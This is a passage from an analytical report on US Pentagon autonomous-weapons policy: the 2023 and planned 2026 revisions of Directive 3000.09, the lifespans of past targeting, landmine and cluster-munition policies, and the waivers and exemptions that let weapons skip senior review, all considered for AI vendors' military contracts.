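Other changes loosened the policy, including a longer list of weapons exempt from senior review. Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the revised directive and none in the original. The new wording is defensible, because no amount of testing can guarantee how complex software will behave against an enemy trying to fool it, but it lets officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

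The lost-communications rule covered armed drones that lose contact with their operators, a practical problem in current wars. Tan describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control.

Dropping the rule may have made less difference than it seems. A drone that starts choosing its own targets has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need senior review under the 2023 text. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the rule under the 2012 text. But the 2023 test depends on whether developers intend the weapon to have an autonomous mode, while the old rule directly specified what had to happen when the link failed.

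The Pentagon also deleted several references to "control". The 2012 directive, for example, referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

The trigger in OpenAI's weapons clause is the phrase "requires human control". The closest language in the directive is in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the 2012 version, a weapon that used software for tasks such as tracking counted as semi-autonomous only if "human control" remained over the selection of targets. The 2023 version uses "operator control" instead and defines an operator as a person, so the substance is probably the same. But the definition only classifies weapons. A weapon that doesn't meet it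 counts as autonomous, and the Pentagon may still field it after senior review. OpenAI would therefore have trouble using the definition to show that policy requires human control of autonomous weapons.

Some of the criticism of the new wording seems overstated. Human Rights Watch worried that the revised definition of "unintended engagement" covered only attacks on the wrong target and left out other accidental harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which would cover at least some of the harm that concerned Human Rights Watch.

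The Pentagon also replaced "shall" with "will" throughout. Human Rights Watch read this as weakening the obligation, but the department's style guide tells drafters not to use "shall".

### Why officials called it a minor change

In its announcement, the Pentagon said the core of the directive was unchanged. An official quoted in Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the update as "a clarification, not a major change". The stated reasons were advances in technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment.

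The 2023 release "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. The 2012 directive was due to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued it or certified it as current. In May 2017, during Trump's first term, the Department of Defense removed the expiry clause in edits that it described as administrative. But a general rule still required the Pentagon to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

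The Pentagon also wanted to clear up confusion. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some outsiders had mistaken the 2012 directive for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, while some leaders inside the department had treated its review process as a barrier to developing them. The original directive required them to get approval but did not explain how to start.

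The 2023 version named an office to receive requests and added a flowchart. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the aim was to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know which criteria they had to meet.

Critics and officials largely agreed about the scale of the change. Human Rights Watch called the new directive inadequate but also wrote that it did not radically alter the old one. "Minor" is a fair description if the change is judged by its effect on the human judgment standard and the two stages of senior review.

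A vendor might measure the change differently. Suppose a company had signed a contract in 2013 that allowed its software in autonomous weapons only if they met the directive's testing standard. If the contract had used a dynamic reference, which follows the directive as it is amended, the 2023 reissue would have weakened the required result from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" and added a geographic limit, and nobody would have had to consult the company about either.

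### The order of June 2026

Trump's order is part of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the autonomy directive and required a review every year, to keep up with AI's changing capabilities. The update must ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and must fit the memorandum's wider policy.

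That policy has four parts. "Adoption" means putting AI into use faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". "Adaptation" means drawing on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers. "Assurance" calls for reliable, controllable and rigorously tested systems, and for preventing any company from disabling AI that the military depends on. "Accountability" means that commanders remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law.

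Officials could cite assurance to keep strict testing or adoption to shorten it. Trump's complaint that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" suggests that the argument for shorter testing would be received more favorably.

The memorandum mentions human oversight only to criticise foreign competitors for showing little regard for it. It does not tell the Pentagon to keep or remove the human judgment standard. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so a vendor who reads the public text may not know all the President's instructions.

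The Pentagon's rulebook already requires a yearly review of every directive, so a yearly review of this one is less of a change than it sounds. But a routine check by a policy office can easily end with no change, while a review that the President has ordered with the stated aim of faster adoption puts more pressure on officials to revise something.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, warning that an update that significantly reduced safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). Much of his argument was about military power. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might restrict US bases or overflights. This would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with hastily fielded weapons. Gallego also questioned whether 90 days was enough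 time to analyse these risks.

In the letter, Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, with a deadline of 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had received no reply about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No draft was public, so Gallego was warning about what a rushed revision might do, and his letter is not evidence of what the Pentagon planned.

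A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited the directive, which contains no such rule. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected a four-star general who made the same mistake. The official's statement may describe how the Pentagon operates now, but it does not commit the department to keeping any particular wording of the directive.

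### Whether the Pentagon has issued the update

The 2023 version of the directive appears to remain in force. News and web searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated version. The searches were not exhaustive, and the Pentagon may have finished an update it has not published.

The delay does not show that the Pentagon has dropped the idea. The 90 days contained only about 62 workdays, far fewer than the department's rulebook allows even for a partial rewrite. Even if officials had begun the full process on the day Trump signed the memorandum, the ordinary timetable would run until late January 2027. The delay could reflect slow bureaucracy, disagreement over the text or a decision to wait, and the public evidence favours none of these explanations.

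Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists include guidance to the armed forces and talks with Congress in December, but no new autonomy directive.

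### The case for another update

Gallego is concerned about speed and weaker safeguards, but those concerns do not show that the 2023 text should stay as it is. Tan thinks the directive needs no overhaul but identifies several places where its definitions are unclear. For example, if an operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks and the formation scatters before the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether they may search for the individual tanks. If they may, the drones could make choices that the operator never considered, while the Pentagon still classed them as semi-autonomous.

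A weapon's classification can also depend on how a military uses it. Tan's example is the Altius drone made by Anduril, an American defence company. By some measures the drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to strike. The same hardware could therefore be semi-autonomous under one set of procedures and autonomous under another. Clearer rules would help testers, commanders and vendors know which requirements apply.

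The more important gap for AI vendors concerns software that plans and carries out a series of steps across many machines. The directive's definitions apply to a weapon system, but Tan points out that the autonomy may increasingly lie in a network that finds a target, recommends a course of action and passes instructions to several weapons. An update that covered such networks could strengthen the policy by including uses of language models that the 2023 text barely addresses.

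Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. Horowitz partly answered this concern by saying that his team had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. General standards remain useful as technology changes. For example, a duty to test a weapon against a realistic enemy makes sense whether the weapon runs on simple rules or on a neural network. Definitions go out of date faster, and a yearly review would let the Pentagon correct them before any gaps become part of routine practice.

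Frequent changes also make weapons harder to design. Engineers need a fairly settled standard, but weapons can take years to develop, so the Pentagon might approve one for development under one version of the directive and field it under another. The Pentagon could keep its policy current and still give engineers a stable standard by issuing technical guidance often and changing the main requirements rarely. The 2023 text already allows this, since it makes the under secretary for policy responsible for guidance on how to apply the directive.

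### How stable the directive has been

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" stayed in the directive for more than a decade under Barack Obama, Trump in his first term and Joe Biden. As far as is publicly known, it has also remained there through the first two years of Trump's second term, including while Hegseth was working to remove vendors' own limits from Pentagon contracts.

Institutions probably deserve some of the credit. Scharre notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so dropping it would hurt the United States diplomatically. The armed forces also have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to make reliability a priority. The missed deadline also fits this view, since a presidential order did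 not quickly lead to a new public text.

The directive may have lasted partly because it demanded so little. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. If the review had never stopped a weapon that commanders wanted, Pentagon leaders had little reason to get rid of it. The new command will be a harder test, because Hegseth wants large numbers of uncrewed weapons soon, and a process that needs three senior signatures at two stages could delay them.

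In the 2023 rewrite, officials kept the human judgment standard but softened the testing language, dropped the lost-communications rule and lengthened the list of exemptions. They also tightened other requirements, and most of them seem to have been trying to make the policy clearer. But officials with different aims could use the same procedure. The standard's long survival is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon will keep its wording, but much weaker evidence that it will keep the tests and reviews that give it practical effect.

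NSPM-11 has also shortened the time vendors can expect the directive's text to stay the same. For most of its history the directive was on a ten-year cycle, so a two-year contract signed in 2013 would have run entirely under one version. A two-year contract signed after June 2026 would probably span two reviews ordered by the president, and if it incorporated the directive by dynamic reference, the vendor would be bound by the result of both.

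## How often other targeting and weapons policies have been reversed

The autonomy directive has kept its central standard since 2012, but US leaders have changed other rules on weapons and targeting much more often. If most such policies last only until the next change of president, a contract that depends on one gives weak protection. Four sets of rules allow a rough test of whether they do: rules on strikes outside war zones, antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and the prevention of civilian harm.

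### Strikes outside war zones

On 22 May 2013, Obama signed rules for drone strikes and raids against suspected terrorists in places such as Yemen and Somalia, which his administration did not treat as active war zones. Officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Senior officials from several agencies reviewed the proposed targets.

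Trump replaced these rules in October 2017. He dropped the requirement that each target threaten Americans, so the military could also target low-ranking fighters. The White House stopped vetting individual targets and instead approved a plan for each country, letting commanders decide on strikes. The default still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but plans could make exceptions, and some set a lower standard for adult men.

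Biden suspended those rules on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and required White House approval for strikes outside war zones while his staff reviewed the policy. In October 2022 he signed permanent rules that restored most of Obama's restrictions and generally required the president to approve each target. In early 2025, Trump's second administration dropped Biden's rules, and Hegseth reportedly signed a directive that returned much of the authority to commanders.

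The public learned about most of these changes late. Obama's officials published a summary of the 2013 rules straight away, but they released the text, with redactions, only in August 2016, after a lawsuit. The 2017 text came out after about three and a half years, and the 2022 text after about nine months. The 2025 rules are still secret. A vendor whose contract followed these rules would have depended for long periods on a text it had no right to read.

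### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmine policy has alternated in the same way. The United States never joined the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, which left presidents free to set most of its rules on them. In 2014, Obama announced that the country would no longer produce or acquire these mines, or use them outside the Korean Peninsula. He put this policy into a presidential directive in 2016, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

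Trump cancelled Obama's restrictions on mines in January 2020. The White House said they could put American troops "at a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Defense Secretary Mark Esper left decisions on using mines to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in each region. In June 2022 Biden restored the ban on using mines outside Korea.

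Late in 2024, Biden approved a transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine that his own policy barred (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). His administration called this a "limited exception", according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The transfer ended a 32-year pause on exporting such weapons, according to a brief that FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, has since updated. A war that began four months before Biden announced the policy in 2022 had changed what his government wanted to do, without any change of president.

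The latest reversal came in an unannounced Department of War (2025) memorandum, which Hegseth signed on 2 December 2025. Trump had already rescinded Biden's presidential policy on mines, and Hegseth cancelled the Pentagon's rules for carrying it out. Interim rules with no geographic limits took effect immediately. Under them, combatant commanders can again approve the use of mines, and they don't have to notify the Secretary until afterwards. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, but he told them what he expected it to contain, including the two main changes he had just made.

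The memo became public 17 days later, when The Washington Post obtained it. The Daily Herald ran the Post's story under the headline *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, and Amnesty International USA dates the first report to 19 December.

Hegseth's interim rules draw heavily on Esper's. Both secretaries wrote, in nearly identical sentences, that they were confident commanders could "properly determine when it is necessary and appropriate to use landmines". A government reversing a policy can often start from the one its predecessor abolished, so the second reversal takes much less work than the first. Trump took three years to replace Obama's landmine policy and about ten months to replace Biden's.

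Some limits remained in place through all these changes. Hegseth kept the rules the United States accepted in the Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty that restricts landmines without banning them. Under the protocol, mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy or deactivate themselves and be detectable with common mine detectors. Armed forces must also record minefields and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

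Hegseth also kept some limits that the treaty does not impose. The Pentagon still will not use persistent mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely, and every activated mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. The commitment on persistent mines dates from a policy President George W. Bush adopted in 2004. It probably lasted because the armed forces had self-destructing mines they already preferred. The limits on where mines could be used and who could approve their use constrained commanders more, and presidents changed those limits repeatedly.

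The policy on cluster munitions has a shorter history. These weapons scatter many small bombs, and the ones that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy limiting the Pentagon after 2018 to cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bombs unexploded. Until then, combatant commanders could approve the older types.

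Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy on 30 November 2017, 13 months before the limit would have taken effect. Commanders could keep using the older weapons until the Pentagon had enough safer ones, with no fixed deadline. The limit had never applied, although Army Technology described the change as the end of a longstanding policy of not using unreliable cluster munitions. Gates's text lasted more than nine years, under Bush, Obama and Trump, all before its main safeguard was due to take effect. Vendors should be wary of a promise like this, because a customer can keep it on paper while it requires almost nothing and drop it when it would start to restrict them.

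A change of party does not guarantee a reversal. Biden reversed Trump's policies on landmines and strikes but left Shanahan's policy in place.

### Civilian protection rules that lost their staff

In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed an action plan to reduce civilian casualties in US operations and improve the military's response when they happen. Under the plan, commands would get specialist staff and better data, and investigators would follow common procedures. Austin built on work by Trump's first-term defence secretaries and on a 2018 mandate from Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In December 2023, he put the plan's main duties in a standing Pentagon instruction.

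About 200 people worked on the programme, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the programme's offices, and the cuts continued into 2026. Congress had written the centre into law in December 2022, so Hegseth could shrink it but could not abolish it without Congress.

The instruction, however, appears to remain in force. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) shows that the service added civilian harm requirements to its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026, while the Pentagon was cutting the staff who knew how to apply such rules. A vendor that had tied its contract to the instruction could have compared the old and current texts and found nothing wrong. A static reference would not have helped either, because it fixes only the text and could not have prevented the staff cuts.

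### The unannounced targeting doctrine of 2026

Targeting doctrine sets out how commanders choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and judge the results. New editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) followed in 2007, 2013 and 2018. On the whole these were periodic updates rather than reversals, although the 2018 edition dropped a numerical threshold for expected civilian deaths, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018* reported.

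The Pentagon approved another revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg disclosed the change on 25 June after seeing internal documents, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises its report. The existing procedures assume that a human operator starts each action. The new text describes systems in which AI could start some steps of the targeting process while a person supervises.

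Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The reported wording does not establish this, because an "action" in targeting can fall short of an attack.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition, divides targeting into six phases:

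1. setting the commander's objectives
2. developing and prioritising targets
3. analysing which weapons or other means would work
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
5. planning and carrying out the mission
6. assessing the results.

Suppose an AI system detects a new group of vehicles in satellite images and, without being asked, opens a file proposing them as a target. It has initiated an action in the second phase, and a commander still has to decide whether to attack. If the system sent a drone to destroy the vehicles on its own initiative, it would be acting in the fifth phase. A weapon that worked this way would normally count as autonomous under the autonomy directive and need senior review, whatever the doctrine allowed.

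The Pentagon's public replies support the narrower reading. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still make decisions about force. Hegseth had told senators in the spring that AI was not making lethal decisions, CNN reported. Both statements describe the tools the military has now, while the doctrine also covers systems it may use later. The new text also contains a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", according to Wondrasek, but he found no accompanying ethical guidelines.

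Even the narrower change could matter a lot. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If software selects which targets to develop and when to present them, a commander may approve every strike and still have little influence over which strikes are proposed.

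The revision looks like the result of long preparation, not a sudden political reversal. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that it followed several years of work and incorporated lessons from operations, and the previous edition was more than seven years old. But the revision came about two months after OpenAI signed its February agreement, and outsiders learned of it two months after that. An attentive vendor might have noticed in May that the Air Force had added 50 revised definitions from joint doctrine to its own targeting publication, but the Air Force's summary of those changes did not mention AI.

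The revision may not have loosened OpenAI's contract. The contract protects high-stakes decisions only where law, regulation or department policy requires human approval. Joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so the older editions may never have "required" approval in the contract's sense. If so, the Pentagon can change the usual role of people in targeting without changing any rule the contract depends on.

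### How long the policies lasted

The figures below run to early December 2026. For the strike rules of 2017, the count stops when Biden suspended them in January 2021.

| Policy and who adopted it | Date | Direction of change | Years in force | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes outside war zones, Obama | May 2013 | Tightened | 4.4 | Summary at once, redacted text in 2016 |
| Strikes outside war zones, Trump | October 2017 | Loosened | 3.3 | Redacted text in 2021 |
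| Strikes outside war zones, Biden | October 2022 | Tightened | 2.4 | Redacted text in 2023 |
| Strikes outside war zones, Trump and Hegseth | Early 2025 | Loosened | 1.8 so far | No |
| Landmines, Obama | June 2014 | Tightened | 5.6 | Yes |
| Landmines, Trump and Esper | January 2020 | Loosened | 2.4 | Yes |
| Landmines, Biden | June 2022 | Tightened | 3.4 | Yes |
| Landmines, Trump and Hegseth | December 2025 | Loosened | 1.0 so far | Only after a leak |
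| Cluster munitions, Gates | June 2008 | Tightened, but only from 2019 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Cluster munitions, Shanahan | November 2017 | Loosened | 9.0 so far | Yes |
| Civilian harm action plan, Austin | August 2022 | Tightened | 2.5 before the cuts | Yes |
| Civilian harm instruction, Austin | December 2023 | Tightened | 1.2 before the cuts | Yes |
| Joint targeting doctrine, Joint Chiefs | September 2018 | Periodic update | 7.5 | Yes |
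| Joint targeting doctrine, Joint Chiefs | April 2026 | Larger role for AI | 0.7 so far | No |
| Herbicides and riot control agents, Ford | April 1975 | Tightened | 51.7 so far | Yes |

Leaders replaced seven policies in the strike, landmine and cluster munition series, not counting Biden's temporary strike rules of 2021. Those seven lasted a median of 3.4 years. This figure underestimates how long policies last in general because it excludes those still in force, such as Shanahan's cluster munition policy, which has already lasted nine years.

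The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. It treats a policy still in force as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. With this correction, the median rises to 4.4 years if the two civilian harm policies count as still in force, and falls back to 3.4 if the staff cuts count as ending them. A typical policy in this group therefore lasted about one presidential term, although with so few cases a single different outcome could move the estimate by a year or more.

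Six of the seven replacements overturned a policy from a president of the other party. The exception was Shanahan's reversal on cluster munitions, which undid a policy from an earlier Republican administration that a Democratic one had left in place. How long a policy lasted therefore depended partly on when in a term it was adopted, which the median does not show. One adopted early could last several years, while one adopted halfway through might last only two or three.

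Of the six policies that overturned the other party's work, Trump's four loosened the rules on using weapons and Biden's two tightened them. Pentagon lawyers also tightened the department's Law of War Manual, its main legal guide for commanders, several times. Savage reports in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that they revised it twice in 2016 after critics called parts of it inaccurate or dangerous. In July 2023 they added a presumption that people are civilians and more guidance on checking targets. Lawfare attributes those changes largely to criticism from experts and members of Congress.

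The critics could do this because the manual was public. They could not have criticized the 2025 strike rules or the 2026 targeting doctrine in the same detail. But publication did not stop presidents from reversing landmine policy, so it seems to help outsiders correct a policy more than preserve it.

### An order that has lasted since 1975

These series make executive policy look fragile partly because policies that change get more attention than policies that stay the same. A fairer test would also include a policy that leaders could have reversed but did not.

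President Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11850 on 8 April 1975, after the US military had sprayed herbicides over large areas of Vietnam and used tear gas in combat there. The order renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around US bases. It also renounced the first use of riot control agents such as tear gas, except defensively to save lives, for example when controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew. The military needs the president's approval in advance even for these exceptions.

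None of the eight presidents since Ford has rewritten the order. A president's signature does not explain this, since Obama and Biden also signed their landmine policies, and publicity does not explain it either.

One likely reason is a bargain with the Senate. Ford wanted the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, but senators disagreed with the executive over whether it covered herbicides and tear gas. Ford maintained that it did not, but offered to renounce most first uses of them as national policy. Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, told senators that no formal legal barrier would stop a later president from changing the policy. He added that doing so would go against the history of the Senate's consent and have grave political consequences. The Senate approved the treaty in December 1974.

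In 1997 the Senate made Ford's order much harder to change. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that the president take no measure to "alter or eliminate" the order. Many of the senators who wanted this condition were protecting the order's exceptions, because the Clinton administration had planned to give up some uses of tear gas in rescues. The condition preserved the order's limits as well as its exceptions, much as a static reference in a contract would.

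In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules on riot control agents were a "straitjacket". The administration did not revoke the order but worked within its exceptions.

The order also likely lasted because military demand for what it restricted was low. The armed forces had ended their large herbicide campaigns before Ford signed it, and its exceptions covered many of the situations in which commanders might want tear gas. The Senate's condition would have faced a much harder test if the order had banned something as useful as armed drones. A single order is not enough to tell how much of its survival came from the Senate and how much from low demand.

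Landmine policy offers a second comparison because some limits in the same memo were kept and others were removed. Hegseth kept the treaty rules and the ban on persistent mines, which no treaty required but which restricted commanders little. He removed the limits that restricted commanders more and rested only on the president's policy. In both cases, the limits that lasted either had an outside commitment behind them or required the military to give up little that it wanted. Ford's order shows that a policy can last a long time, but this is not typical, since the median lifespan is still 4.4 years when the order is included.

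### Applying the record to AI contracts

The current autonomy directive was just over three years old when OpenAI signed its agreement in February 2026. Excluding the civilian harm rules and periodic doctrine updates, six of the later policies in the table reached that age, and leaders ended three of them within the next two years. A reasonable first guess is therefore that the directive has an even chance of changing during a two-year contract.

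But all three of those changes came after the White House had passed to the other party. A two-year contract signed in early 2026 would expire before the next president takes office in January 2029, so the more relevant risk is that the administration that signed it will change the policy. Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive makes this risk larger than the older cases suggest. The directive's survival through Trump's first term and the missed September deadline are reasons to think it is smaller.

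Party politics may also matter less for AI than for landmines. Presidents of both parties kept the human judgment standard, which suggests that they saw it as a practical military rule rather than the other party's policy. The public fight between Hegseth and Anthropic could change that by making limits on military AI a partisan issue. The directive might then start to change with the party in power, as landmine policy has, and a later administration could tighten it as easily as this one could loosen it.

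Landmine and tear gas rules also concern physical objects that troops and outsiders can recognise. An observer can often tell that someone laid a mine, and can tell from its design whether it should self-destruct. AI policy mostly governs how people and software make a decision together, which leaves far less visible evidence. How long a policy's text has lasted is therefore a weaker guide to practice for AI than for mines or tear gas. The Pentagon could keep the directive for another decade while giving software a much larger part in choosing targets.

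None of the policies in these series is known to have set the limits in a commercial AI contract, so they provide no direct evidence on whether vendors can make a policy harder to change. A president who loosened the landmine rules did not risk losing a supplier's software. Vendors whose products the military badly needed might make a reversal harder, but only if they learned of it in time and were willing to object.

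## Waivers, exemptions and systems the policy does not cover

The Pentagon can field an autonomous weapon without senior review and without changing its autonomy directive. Under *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a system can avoid the two rounds of approval by top officials in three ways.

| Route | What no longer applies | Who decides | Record of the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
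| Waiver | Senior review | The Deputy Secretary | Notice to Congress within 30 days |
| Exemption | Senior review | At first, the service or agency developing the weapon | An internal document |
| Outside the scope | The whole directive | Nobody in particular | None required |

In all three cases the Pentagon would still be following the directive, so a vendor whose contract only requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy would have no contractual grounds to object.

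### What the Deputy Secretary can waive

The Deputy Secretary can grant a waiver only for "urgent military need". The request must come from one of the four officials who carry out the reviews, who are the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Any of them can ask without the others' agreement. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit a waiver to a single weapon, set an end date for it or require the weapon to go through review later.

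There are good reasons to allow waivers. If an enemy began jamming the drones that American troops relied on, and a contractor had software that let the drones finish an attack without a radio link, troops could die during months of review. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's loopholes, but recommended limiting its use rather than abolishing it.

The waiver covers only the approval requirement and the section that describes how the review works. The human judgment standard, the testing rules and the duty to follow the law of war are elsewhere in the directive, so they still apply. The armed services also have a separate duty to have lawyers examine the weapon, and the senior reviewers normally have to confirm that this was done. After a waiver, the legal examination is still required, but the senior reviewers no longer have to check that it happened, so the service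 that wants the weapon judges its own compliance.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could also set aside the requirements that still apply after a waiver, except where they repeat the law, because they are only policy.

### Exempt weapons, and a gun with a stop button

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
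- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

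The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had three exempt classes, and the 2023 version added one for defending uncrewed vehicles. The new exemption is worded more loosely than the one for bases and crewed vehicles, because it does not limit the weapon to local defence or to sudden or massed attacks.

The defensive exemptions exist because a missile or a swarm of drones can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. American warships have carried automated defences such as the Phalanx gun for decades, and Human Rights Watch accepts that exempting such defences may be legitimate. Exempt weapons must still meet the human judgment standard, pass testing and legal review, and get the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.

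A small design change can move a weapon into one of these classes. Suppose a company builds an automated gun to protect a base from attack drones. In the first design, the gun detects a drone, classifies it as hostile and fires before anyone can interrupt it. As an autonomous weapon, it needs three signatures before development and three more before fielding. If the engineers then add a screen and a stop button but leave the targeting software unchanged, the gun becomes operator-supervised and needs none of the six signatures.

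| Version of the gun | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stop button, guarding a staffed base | Yes | No operator can intervene |
| Stop button added | No | Supervised defence of a base |
| Stop button, defending a deployed uncrewed boat | No, since 2023 | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
| Stop button, but also fires at attackers on foot | Yes | People are not equipment |
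| Stop button, but sent out to hunt the trucks that launch the drones | Yes | No longer defence of the base |

The stop button is a safety feature, so the different treatment makes some sense, but an operator may not have time to use it. The directive requires that an operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If 30 drones arrive in 20 seconds, a soldier might not notice in time that one is friendly. A strict reader would conclude that the gun does not qualify as operator-supervised, but the service developing it makes that judgment first. The service must document its reasons, and the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises on the classification only when asked.

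Commanders need senior approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its class. This limits the damage from a generous classification, but only if someone notices the change in use.

Counter-drone programmes are also under pressure to move fast. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a memo of 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. He still expects legal reviews, and Vincent does not report any change to the autonomy directive. But officials who have to explain every delay have a reason to accept a stop button as good enough.

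### How many weapons have been through review

The only public figure is still the Pentagon's from 2019, which was zero. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that all those meeting them had received waivers. The Congressional Research Service offered a simpler explanation at the time, that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

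After the 2023 update, officials became less forthcoming. A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said at an August 2023 conference that "we have started that process" but that the details were "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This suggests that at least one weapon was under review, though the official may only have meant that the new procedures were running. In September, a spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that in November a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

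In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. The Pentagon has a good reason not to name a weapon under review, because naming it could help an enemy prepare for it. A yearly total would reveal much less, and the 2019 statement was in effect a total.

Members of Congress may know more, because the statute reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the Secretary to send the defence committees an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons. The report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed review. The first was due on 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant, so it should have settled what the 2019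 statement meant. The reports must be unclassified apart from an optional annex, but the statute does not require anyone to publish them.

Exempt weapons could be largely missing from these lists, because they need neither senior approval nor a waiver. Congress has since added legal reviews to the reporting requirement, so an exempt lethal weapon might appear during its legal review.

### What section 1061 requires

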